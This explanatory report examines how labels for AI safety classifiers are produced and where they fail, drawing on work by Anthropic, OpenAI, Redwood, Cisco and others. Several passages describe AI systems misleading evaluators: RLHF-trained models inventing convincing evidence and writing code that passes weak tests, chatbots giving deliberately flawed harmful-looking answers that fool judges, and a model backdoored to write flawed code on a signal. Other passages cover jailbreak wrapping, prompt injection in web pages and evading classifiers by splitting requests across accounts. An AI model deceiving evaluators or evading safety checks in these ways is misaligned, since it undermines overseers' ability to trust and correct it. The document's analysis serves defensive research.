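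The share of harmful content that one classifier catches can also be a poor guide to how much the whole system catches. According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, the company uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content its slower reasoning model should assess. If, for example, the small classifiers catch 90 per cent of harmful content and the reasoning model catches 95 per cent of what reaches it, the system catches only 85.5 per cent.

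Anthropic's published figures mostly cover interruptions and attacks. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, report the flag rate on live traffic and the number of serious vulnerabilities found per attempt. The attack results are more useful than recall on a fixed test for judging protection against a determined adversary. Neither figure shows what share of harmful requests in ordinary traffic gets through.

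Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* argues that an engineer choosing a tool to detect child sexual abuse material typically can't find out how it was trained or how often it misses AI-generated images. It calls for model cards, standard documents that describe a model's training and performance. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists one for the company's classifier of such images.

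## Using language models as labellers

Language models now do much of the work that Redwood and OpenAI paid people to do in 2022. They can write examples, label existing ones, or replace the trained classifier by judging each message as it arrives. For example, OpenAI used a model to determine which images broke the rules when it tested its image filters.

| Use | What the model receives | What it produces | Result of a mistake |
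|---|---|---|---|
| Generating examples | A description of the text wanted | A new text with an intended label | The classifier trains on a wrong label |
| Labelling examples | Labelling instructions and one example | A label | Training or testing uses a wrong label |
| Judging at run time | An operator's policy and a live message | A verdict | The system blocks a harmless message or passes a harmful one |

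Generated examples and model labels go into a dataset, where people can still check them. A run-time verdict takes effect at once.

### Writing examples to order

Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers mainly on generated text. Sharma and colleagues describe the process, leaving out some details for security:

1. The team writes a constitution that lists harmful and harmless kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining high-school chemistry.
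2. A model without training to avoid harm writes queries that cover the lists.
3. The same model writes harmful and harmless replies to each query.
4. Another prompted model removes texts in which the generator refused by accident.
5. The team multiplies the remaining texts by translating them, paraphrasing them or wrapping them in known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safeguards.
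6. A model invents further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
7. The team adds harmless queries and replies collected from outside contractors, to keep false alarms down.

Each generated text is labelled according to what the model was told to write, so nobody has to label the texts one by one. But if the model refuses to write a harmful reply and the refusal stays in the data with the label "harmful", the classifier learns that refusals are harmful. Refusals can be very common with an ordinary chatbot. In *Dialectics of Alignment*, Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 for safe but informative answers to harmful questions, and it refused outright about 75 per cent of the time.

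Anthropic's classifier for replies has to act before a reply is finished, so the team trained it to predict the full reply's label from every opening portion. If the full reply is harmful, even a harmless first sentence therefore counts as harmful in training.

In automated tests, a system with these classifiers refused over 95 per cent of attacks held out from training, compared with 14 per cent without them. The team judged whether an attack had extracted dangerous information by comparing replies with rubrics that a model had written, so models helped with both the training data and the marking. For a more independent check, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an earlier version. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody found a way to make it answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail of an unrestricted model. The earlier version also refused many more harmless requests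 than the later one.

### Why OpenAI's extra examples did damage

In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found that their classifier got worse when they tripled its training data with generated examples. They labelled some of these texts by what the prompt had asked for, so a text counted as harmful if the prompt had requested harmful text. For others, the prompt contained several existing examples, and if those were all harmful or all safe, the new text got the same label.

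Generated text also helped in the same project. For some rare categories, the team showed GPT-3 existing harmful examples, sent its imitations to labellers and inspected the texts by hand. They reported a "nontrivial performance improvement" from this. A likely reason for the difference is that people checked the second set of labels, but the two sets also differed in size and subject, so the comparison is not controlled.

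The damage probably depended on how good the existing labels were. Suppose a team has 100,000 examples, 1 per cent of them wrongly labelled, and adds 200,000 generated ones with 10 per cent wrong. The number of wrong labels rises from 1,000 to 21,000, and their share from 1 to 7 per cent. A team that starts with only 500 labelled examples might still gain a lot from the same generated set. Markov and colleagues note that many of the studies in which synthetic data helped started with only a handful of labels.

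Since then, developers have become more careful about what they ask models to write. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a constitution that its developers finalise before generating any examples. It covers both harmful behaviour and legitimate contexts such as journalism, victim support and historical discussion. The developers use it to generate harmless examples that share the topic and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent. OpenAI's templates had no such harmless sentences about demographic groups.

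Better generation of synthetic examples doesn't overturn the 2022 result. Anthropic was working on chemical weapons, where real examples are scarce, so it probably had no large set of good human labels for synthetic examples to dilute. Its later work also leaves open a role for real data, since Cunningham and colleagues suggest that their classifiers could improve with examples closer to live traffic and with synthetic examples aimed at the boundary between harmful and harmless.

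### Three models against three people

A model labeller reads the instructions and an example and returns a label, as a person would. A team can run it on a large dataset and train a smaller classifier on the resulting labels. Berlin and Swanda recommend this because models applied their long constitutions more consistently than people did.

Four people labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, using the same constitutions as three models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. The researchers compared how often a fixed trio of these people and the trio of models were not unanimous on whether a conversation showed harmful intent.

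| Category | Split among three people, per 1,000 | Split among three models, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

For crime, that is 118 of the 392 conversations for the people and 33 for the models. For harassment, the gap is about two conversations. HarmBench has no hate speech category, so agreement on hate speech was easy. The evidence in favour of models therefore comes almost entirely from crime.

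Berlin and Swanda examined all 91 cases in which the majority of people and the majority of models disagreed about intent. The human labellers repeatedly made two errors. They left the crime category blank after choosing a neighbouring one, or they flagged alarming content, such as a death threat with no identifiable target, without applying the rules.

The first error could explain much of the gap on crime. A trio is split whenever one member differs from the other two, so one labeller who wrongly left crime blank in a quarter of conversations could produce 250 splits per 1,000. The models judged each category separately, so they could not make this mistake.

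Language models can also flag acceptable content. On real chatbot conversations, GPT-5.4 Nano, a smaller model, disagreed with Opus far more often than the larger models did, and in 93 per cent of those disagreements it had flagged something that Opus passed. It treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. Any advantage over human labellers is therefore specific to particular models.

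Both authors work for Cisco AI Defense, which sells detection systems and would benefit if models could replace paid labellers. They also wrote the constitutions and have not released them, because the documents describe harmful behaviour in detail. Outsiders can therefore test the general method but can't repeat this comparison exactly.

### When models agree and are wrong

Consistency is useful, but labels can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Suppose three labellers each get one conversation in ten wrong, independently. All three will agree on 73 per cent of conversations and will be wrong together on only 0.1 per cent. Now suppose three models mislabel the same tenth of the conversations and no others. They will agree on every conversation and be wrong together on 10 per cent. Each model is as accurate as each of the first three labellers, but the models never disagree,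 so comparing their labels cannot reveal the errors.

Berlin and Swanda used models from different companies to reduce this risk, but warn that models of the same generation may still share biases. They also cite research showing that models tend to favour text they generated themselves, which is a reason not to let one model both write the examples and label them.

Their own results show that models can agree closely and still label inaccurately. The three models split on fewer than 4 per cent of the HarmBench conversations, yet revisions to the harassment constitution raised its F1 score from 0.47 to only 0.65. On real conversations, replacing a one-paragraph definition with the constitution cut disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Opus about harassing content from 47.2 to 1.5 per 1,000. Part of that fall may come from flagging fewer conversations, since two models can easily agree about a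 category that almost never applies. The constitution excludes fiction without a real target and hostility towards an AI, and in some samples as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment.

Models disagree much more when their instructions are vaguer. In the Apple study that inferred labellers' rules from their labels, Oesterling and colleagues had five models judge replies about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a chatbot dataset without detailed guidelines. Every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of the replies, even pairs from the same model family.

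These figures need converting before they can be compared with Cisco's. When three labellers split on a yes-or-no question, two of the three pairs disagree, so the share of splits is one and a half times the average disagreement between pairs. On crime, pairs of Cisco's models disagreed about 5.6 per cent of the time and pairs of its people about 20 per cent. Apple's older and mostly smaller models, with little guidance, were roughly as consistent as Cisco's people or somewhat more so. The comparison is loose because the texts were different, but it suggests that an advantage measured with the best models and a detailed rulebook won't automatically carry over to a cheaper setup.

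How well a model's labels match human judgement depends on which people check them. Hashemzadeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether chatbots' replies were safe. Three of the paper's authors then rechecked 76 replies that it had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. Of the 76 it had called unsafe, one author marked 5 as safe, another 7 and the third 15. The paper reports an average of 11.3 per cent, though these counts give 11.8. Using authors spared outside workers from reading the material, but the authors had a stake in whether the judge behind their results looked reliable.

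They conclude that the judge is stricter than people, since people rarely objected to replies it had called safe. But whether it is stricter overall depends on the mix of replies. The judge called 90.8 per cent of the replies from the paper's main model safe. If the same disagreement rates applied to 1,000 of those replies, people would clear about 11 of the 92 that the judge called unsafe and object to about 16 of the 908 that it called safe. The judge would then slightly understate the harm, because even a low rate of disagreement can produce most of the errors when it applies to a much larger group. The 16 is very uncertain, because it comes from only four objections.

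Changing the judge can also change the scores. When Claude Opus replaced GPT-4o, the main model's safety score rose from 90.8 to 95.3 per cent, and that of its base model, Mistral-7B, rose from 17 per cent to an average of about 36. Both judges ranked the main model far above Mistral-7B, so either is adequate for comparing the two, but neither is reliable enough to support a claim that a given percentage of replies is harmful.

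### A classifier that reads the policy

A trained classifier has its definition of harm built into its weights. If the operators change the definition, they have to relabel examples and train the classifier again. A classifier that reads a written policy receives the definition with each message, so operators can change the definition by editing the policy.

To label content with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes a policy and sends it to the model with the content. The model reasons about how the policy applies and returns a label. Anyone can download the model, and *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance* (2026) lists two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) dates the smaller version to October 2025 and describes it as a model trained further from OpenAI's gpt-oss to reason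 from a supplied policy.

A policy reads much like the instructions for human labellers. *CourtGuard* (2026) reproduces one in which each category has a list of violations, labelled 1, and a list of allowed content, labelled 0. For example, diagnosing a medical condition without stating uncertainty or suggesting seeing a professional is a violation, while general educational information is allowed. A service for doctors could remove the rule on diagnoses and apply the new policy to the next message.

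Berlin and Swanda tested the smaller version on real conversations. When it used their constitution instead of a one-paragraph definition, its disagreement with Opus about harassing content fell from 29.3 to 1.9 per 1,000, close to the results for much larger models. However, in some tests up to 4.8 per cent of its outputs were not in the required format, and the researchers excluded those conversations. A live system can't do this and has to block the message, let it through or try again. At the worst rate, this would happen 48 times per 1,000 messages, far more often than the model disagreed with Opus when using the constitution.

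Anthropic also began with prompted classifiers and had outsiders attack them. Sharma and colleagues then chose to fine-tune a classifier, partly to train it against weaknesses they had found and partly because a specialised model can need much less computing. An operator whose model reads a written policy can close a gap by adding a rule, but the rule helps only if the model recognises that a disguised request falls under it. The computing required is also an obstacle on a busy service, so OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content its reasoning model will assess.

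A written policy replaces the training labels, but the operator still needs labels for testing. *OpenGuardrails* (2025), which presents another guard with a configurable policy, argues that inconsistent labelling criteria in public benchmarks make evaluations unreliable. The problem is worse when every operator has a different policy. If the service for doctors tests its classifier on a benchmark that forbids diagnoses, each correct verdict on a diagnosis counts as a miss. The service needs people to label some diagnoses under the new policy to find out whether its edited rule works.

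### Dividing the work between models and people

It is sensible to have models assign the routine labels while people decide the policy, prepare gold items, audit the results and settle disputes. Berlin and Swanda's workflow divides part of the work this way. Models from several companies label real conversations, and another model traces each disagreement to a section of the constitution and drafts a correction. A person accepts, changes or rejects the draft, and the team reruns the same conversations to check for side effects. Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that some drafts still mislead the reviewers, and that disagreement alone may not reveal rare cases.

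A team that sends only disputed items to people will never see the mistakes its models share. Suppose three models label 100,000 messages and agree on 95,000, and people label the other 5,000. If the models are wrong on 1 per cent of the messages they agree about, 950 wrong labels enter the dataset. Auditing a random 1,000 of the agreed messages would add a fifth to the human workload and find about ten of these mistakes. Those ten could reveal a misreading that the team can fix by changing the instructions, although the audit alone wouldn't correct the rest of the dataset.

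Disagreement between models is useful for choosing difficult examples. *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues at Google and UCLA, 2026) describes a system that generates images that are borderline cases under a written policy. One shows live puppies for sale in a shopping mall, displayed in transparent compartments like snacks in a vending machine. A target classifier and three model raters judge each image. The system selects the image if the raters all disagree with the classifier or disagree with each other. If they disagree with each other, they read one another's arguments and vote again, and three stronger models decide any cases that are still unresolved.

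The classifier and raters agreed on 347 of 392 proposed images. The raters contradicted the classifier on 7 and split on 38. Only 11 images reached the stronger models. The three raters were the same model called three times, so their agreement is weak evidence that a label is right.

The selected images were stored, and when the classifier judged a new image, the system put the four most similar ones in the prompt with their labels. This didn't change the classifier's weights. The researchers tested the method on 918 images that an older model had got wrong when it had no policy to follow.

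| What the classifier received | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| No policy or examples | 87.5% |
| Policy | 41.3% |
| Policy and examples from 350 unselected images | 29.7% |
| Policy and examples from 50 selected images | 24.5% |

The written policy made the largest difference. The advantage of selected over unselected images is less certain, because their confidence intervals overlap slightly, and the selected images barely helped when an older set of models had produced them. The test is also a weak measure of false alarms, because only 46 of the 918 images were safe. The best version's published precision of 97.1 per cent, though high, implies that it wrongly flagged about 20 of those 46.

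Two trained experts also labelled 100 images from the disagreement-guided process and 100 from an ordinary one, without knowing which were which. They disagreed on 24 of the first group and 17 of the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Images that models disagree on may therefore be little or no harder for people. A team that wants to find ambiguities in its policy still needs to show some images to people.

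All these checks assume that the human labels come from humans. A crowd worker paid by the item could paste each text into a chatbot and submit its answer. Ordinary gold items might not reveal this, because a good model would pass them. The worker's close agreement with the team's own model labeller would then look like evidence that the model matches human judgement. To detect this, a team could include gold items that common models are known to get wrong. A worker who repeats the models' mistakes on many of these items may be using a model, or may have misread the rule in the same way, so the team should ask before it rejects the work.

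## Harms that labelled examples capture poorly

Every method described so far depends on a person who can look at an example and judge whether it is harmful. Sometimes the law forbids labellers to look at the example. In other cases they can't tell whether it is harmful, or the harm lies outside the example they were given. A correct label can also become wrong a year later. Clearer instructions and extra labels do little to solve these problems.

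### Material that labellers may not see

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is a crime in the United States and the United Kingdom, and training a classifier is not a general defence. A company therefore can't collect such images and send them to a vendor for labelling. A few authorised bodies examine them instead. American companies must report the images they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. In Britain, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation assess images under an agreement with police and prosecutors.

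These bodies share their judgements as hashes, short codes calculated from each image. A company hashes every upload and checks the list for a match, so it never needs to hold the original images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes. Perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stay similar when someone resizes or recompresses the image, and the system flags any upload whose hash is close enough to one on the list. Each hash on the list amounts to a label that an authorised analyst gave once and many companies reuse.

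Hash matching can't recognise a child sexual abuse image that no analyst has seen, such as a newly generated one. Finding such images requires a classifier, which an authorised body can train on material it lawfully holds. A company can also train one classifier on lawful adult pornography and another to estimate ages from ordinary photographs, then flag images that the first rates as pornographic and the second as showing a child. But neither classifier has been trained on actual abuse images, and the company can't assemble a test set of them to measure how many it misses. This may partly explain Tech Policy Press's complaint that engineers can't find out how often such tools miss AI-generated images.

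Secrecy causes a similar problem with nuclear weapons. On 21 August 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic was already running a nuclear classifier on a limited amount of traffic to Claude, its chatbot. It had built the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. The agency couldn't reveal classified information to explain which details were dangerous, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they worked around both limits:

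1. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The agency wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that it could share with Anthropic.
3. Anthropic built a classifier from the list.
4. Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of synthetic ones, each with an expected label.
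5. The agency checked the classifier's scores against those labels, and Anthropic revised the classifier and repeated the test.

Under this arrangement, the agency's experts labelled prompts without having to write down everything they knew, because an official can confirm that a prompt is dangerous without explaining why.

In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73 per cent of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts, so roughly 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent by the 3/n rule. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real catches if worrying conversations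 are rare.

The test also can't reveal dangers missing from the shareable list, because the prompts came from the same agency's guidance. Anthropic reports that the deployed classifier caught some of the company's red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but the red-teamers were writing deliberately alarming prompts, and someone with real expertise might ask more discreetly.

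### Mistakes that people approve

Many labellers can't tell whether computer code is safe. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark, SusVibes, in which coding agents often wrote programs that did what the user wanted but contained security vulnerabilities. A labeller who runs such a program and sees it work has little reason to mark it harmful.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make wrong answers harder to spot. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for outputs that people are likely to approve. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF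 without knowing which were which. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that they approved.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had become barely more accurate. On the reading task, the trained models gave more consistent arguments and invented more convincing evidence. On the programming task, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read but still passed the few tests the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

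Extra labels can make such errors worse, as with the coded slur. If each reader independently approves a wrong answer 65.1 per cent of the time, a majority of three readers will approve it 72 per cent of the time.

The experiment measured correctness, not harm, and used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The programming reward stood in for human approval but checked only two simple tests, so it directly encouraged code that passes simple tests. Still, the time limits allowed much more time than ordinary safety labelling does, and a labeller who judges two examples a minute would probably miss more.

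Experts can also be fooled by text that looks more dangerous than it is. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) found that some chatbots answer harmful requests with instructions that sound dangerous but contain deliberate flaws. Every tested judge that read only the output mistook these replies for real help. Whether "harmful" is the wrong label for them depends on what the label is for. An operator may want to block anything that resembles weapons instructions, but a researcher who counts these replies as harmful will overestimate how much dangerous help the chatbot gives.

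In the 2025 study, probes that read the model's internal activations reliably separated deliberately flawed answers from honest ones. A similar probe had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to write flawed code on a signal, but when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own models, it did little better than guessing. A likely reason is that their models often had no correct answer to hide.

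### What experts can add, and how long it takes

In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral candidates with relevant expertise assess answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions. The candidates checked the facts and looked for missing steps that would stop someone from following the instructions. They then scored each answer for executability (how complete and workable the instructions were), net-new risk (how much the answer added to what people could already find) and overall harm.

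Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.57 for overall harm, but 0.81 for executability and 0.77 for net-new risk. The researchers attribute the difference to the unstated weight each expert gives to severity and detail when scoring overall harm. Experts can agree that one answer describes a mild hazard in workable detail and another describes a catastrophic hazard with no usable detail, yet disagree about which is worse. With separate scores, whoever writes the policy makes that decision. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the scales had different lengths and only three people took part.

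Each answer took an average of 1.47 hours to assess, plus 0.62 hours for every round of review. A labeller judging two of Redwood's story snippets a minute could judge 176 in the time of one assessment.

Li and colleagues therefore gave a language model some of the experts' tools. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked directly to rate net-new risk, its agreement with the experts was 0.40 on weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. Agreement rose to 0.72 when the system split the answer into claims and searched for public sources on each. This suggests that part of what a non-expert lacks is information that can be looked up.

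Showing labellers more examples may not help much. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), people read a model's long written reasoning and predicted whether it would lead to a safe answer. Those who had first studied labelled examples reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.57 for those who hadn't, a difference well within the margin of error. The trained group also agreed with each other less, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.29 against 0.50. One person studied the examples for over an hour and still found no consistent way to judge them.

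### Text the classifier doesn't understand

A classifier can also miss harm because it doesn't understand the text, even if every labeller did. Redwood treated these failures separately from failures on text that its models did understand. In *Redwood Research's current project*, Shlegeris describes a simple check for understanding. The researchers had a story-writing model continue the story from the prompt and completion. If the next sentences treated the character as hurt, the researchers assumed that the model had understood the injury.

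Smaller models failed this check on the priests' deadly spells, but Redwood excused that miss. It did count the miss on the gunshot that had the expected effect, because the continuation implied that someone had been hurt.

The check has some weaknesses. A model's continuations vary, and Shlegeris didn't know how many of them should mention the injury for the miss to count. The classifier and the story writer were also different models, so a continuation that mentions the injury shows that the story writer could infer it, but the classifier may still have been unable to recognise it.

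Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* describes a classifier's failure to understand a text as a failure of capability. Using a larger model might fix this, but the researchers might learn little about how to make a capable system avoid harm. The team proposed counting only vividly described injuries and training the story-writing model itself to avoid them. A model too weak to describe an injury would then almost never fail, and any model that did fail would have shown that it was capable enough to do better.

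Excusing misunderstandings makes sense for Redwood's research, which used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes that only a highly capable system could cause. An operator has less reason to excuse them, since readers are exposed to the same harm whether or not the model understood the text. The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy. If a model can't connect "they were successful" with the spells, more labelled examples of stabbings are unlikely to help, but a larger model might. If it understands the injury but gives it a low score, more labels or a lower threshold may be enough.

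Shlegeris also considered having the classifier reject any text it couldn't interpret. This would protect readers from both kinds of failure, but the classifier would have to identify such text reliably. Ordinary harm labels don't train it to do that, because they record only whether someone was hurt.

### Harm spread over many messages

A reply can be kind in one conversation and dangerous in another. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) therefore labelled each reply from Replika, a companion chatbot, in light of the message before it. Agreeing with someone's gloomy mood may be supportive after a bad day at work but harmful if the person has just mentioned suicide. The preceding message is often enough context to judge such replies, but it may not be when an attacker spreads a request over twenty turns.

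Labellers can judge whole conversations consistently if the harm is clear. For *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), five people listened to each of 160 spoken dialogues, 100 of which the researchers had deliberately altered to include something unsafe. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.85 on whether a dialogue was safe and 0.92 on severity. It could be much lower if every turn is harmless and only the direction of the conversation is suspicious.

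Some projects collect more than one label for each conversation. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) has people mark the turns and phrases that provide the evidence. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) adds the kind of malicious intent, its severity and the reasoning behind the judgement. *LLaVAShield* (2025) uses 4,484 annotated dialogues with text and images to train a model that judges the user and the chatbot separately. These labels take longer to produce, but a reviewer can check them without rereading the whole conversation.

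Labels on individual conversations don't capture the harm when someone divides a dangerous project between accounts. Suppose the project needs answers to five questions, and 1,000 innocent people ask each question every month. A labeller should mark all five questions as acceptable, and a classifier trained on those labels will too. The evidence of harm is that one person asked all five, and if they used a different account for each question, that evidence doesn't appear in any of the conversations.

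An operator could link accounts by payment details or timing and have reviewers judge the linked conversations together. But most groups of linked accounts would be innocent, and reviewers would see much more of people's private lives. Anthropic's hierarchical summarisation system reviews several flagged conversations at once. This provides some of the missing context, but a conversation must look suspicious by itself before the system reviews it.

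### Judging what an agent did

AI agents take actions, such as running commands or sending emails, and the record of a single run may contain dozens of them. One way to judge the record is to reuse a guard model built for chat. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested guards by dividing each record into turns, each an exchange between user and agent, and counting the run as unsafe if the guard flagged any turn. This rule makes false alarms more likely in longer runs. A guard that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless turns would flag about 39 per cent of harmless 50-turn runs, if its errors were independent.

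Labelling each turn separately can also miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. An agent might open a file of passwords to fix a login problem and later upload a folder to a public site. Either action can be legitimate, but together they may expose the passwords. *BraveGuard* (2026) labels complete runs because the safety of an action can depend on files the agent opened earlier or on what it sends over the network afterwards.

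A label for the whole run comes too late to prevent harm, so some projects also label individual steps. *DreamGuard* (2026) marks the first action that would cause a concrete hazard. An action that merely looks sensitive doesn't count. Where no reliable label exists, GPT-5.1 suggests the step, two people review it independently, and the team settles disagreements. If the record doesn't show clearly where the danger began, the researchers keep the run's overall label but exclude the run from timing measurements.

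Reviewers assign these labels knowing what happened after an action, but the guard must decide before it happens. If the only sign that a file was irreplaceable is an error message ten seconds after its deletion, the guard can't be expected to have known. The timing results also describe the easier cases, because unclear runs were left out.

Other projects give labellers more choices than safe and unsafe. *StepGuard* (2026) records separately whether a run contained a source of risk and whether the agent behaved unsafely. An agent that reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and ignores them has encountered a risk but behaved safely. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) labels each action as one to execute, refuse or ask the user about. "Ask" is the right label when an action could be fine but its target or the user's intention is unclear. Two language models chose the labels, and the researchers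 settled disagreements. When the researchers audited the whole test set, human agreement was 92 per cent.

Harmless requests can also lead to harm, so labelling what users ask for isn't enough. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) searches for such cases with an automatic evaluator. Three people then check a selection of runs, both flagged and passed, and decide by majority vote. The paper's "true positive rate" is the evaluator's precision, not its recall.

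Omissions are even harder to label. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* argues that existing guards mostly check whether an agent did something forbidden, and overlook duties it left undone. If an agent changes a patient's appointment and never tells the patient, every recorded action may be correct. A labeller can find the failure only with a list of what the agent was supposed to do.

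The record that labellers read may not show an action's effect. The same delete command can clear a temporary folder or destroy the only copy of someone's research, and adding more labellers won't settle which happened. A team can instead run the agent on a test system and inspect the files afterwards, or have software check each action against stated requirements before it runs. Someone still has to decide which changes count as harm, but they can use evidence from the system instead of guessing from the record.

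### Labels that go out of date

A correct label can become wrong when the labelling rule changes. If Redwood had decided that robots count as victims, some of its correct labels would have become mistakes. A label can also become wrong when a harmless phrase turns into a coded insult. Events can also change what people talk about. During news about the Middle East, Anthropic's nuclear classifier flagged conversations that were only about current events. The company's system correctly classified them as harmless when it reviewed several flagged conversations together.

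Labellers applying the same rule can become less accurate as chatbots change. The 2025 study of strategic dishonesty found that more capable models wrote more convincing fake instructions. Wen and colleagues found that training for human approval made wrong answers more persuasive. A labeller who passed an audit on last year's replies may therefore do worse on this year's, and old gold items won't reveal the decline.

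The flag rate is the cheapest warning sign, but it can rise because harm has increased, because the subject has changed or because the chatbot writes differently. Two small labelling exercises can help to tell these apart:

- Have people relabel a random sample of old examples under the current instructions. If many labels change, the rule or the labellers' reading of it has moved.
- Have people label a random sample of recent traffic, and compare the classifier's errors with those on an earlier sample. If errors have increased but the old labels still hold, the traffic has probably changed.

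People never repeat every label exactly, so the first exercise needs a comparison group that relabels the same examples under the old instructions. If both groups change 5 per cent of the old labels, the new rule isn't the cause. With 400 labels, a measured change of 5 per cent means the true figure is probably between 3 and 8 per cent.

Relabelling costs depend mainly on the expertise required. The table is based on one label per example with no review, and on hypothetical pay of $15 an hour for story labellers and $100 an hour for scientists.

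| | Redwood's stories | *SciHazard*'s scientific answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time per label | 30 seconds | 1.47 hours |
| Time for 1,000 labels | 8 hours | 1,470 hours |
| Cost of 1,000 labels | $125 | $147,000 |

At these rates, relabelling Redwood's whole training set of 166,210 snippets would take about 1,385 hours and cost roughly $21,000. A team can usually avoid most of this by having a language model apply the old and new rules to every example, and sending people only those where the verdict changes. If the verdict changed for 3 per cent of the snippets, people would reread about 5,000, which would take 42 hours. They should also check a random sample of the rest, in case the model misapplied the new rule.

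For the scientific answers, even 3 per cent could be expensive, so a team may do better to store separate scores for executability and net-new risk. If the operator decides to allow workable instructions that anyone can find in a textbook, it can recalculate the labels from those scores without asking the experts again. The net-new risk scores will still go out of date, because information that was hard to find in 2026 may be easy to find a year later.
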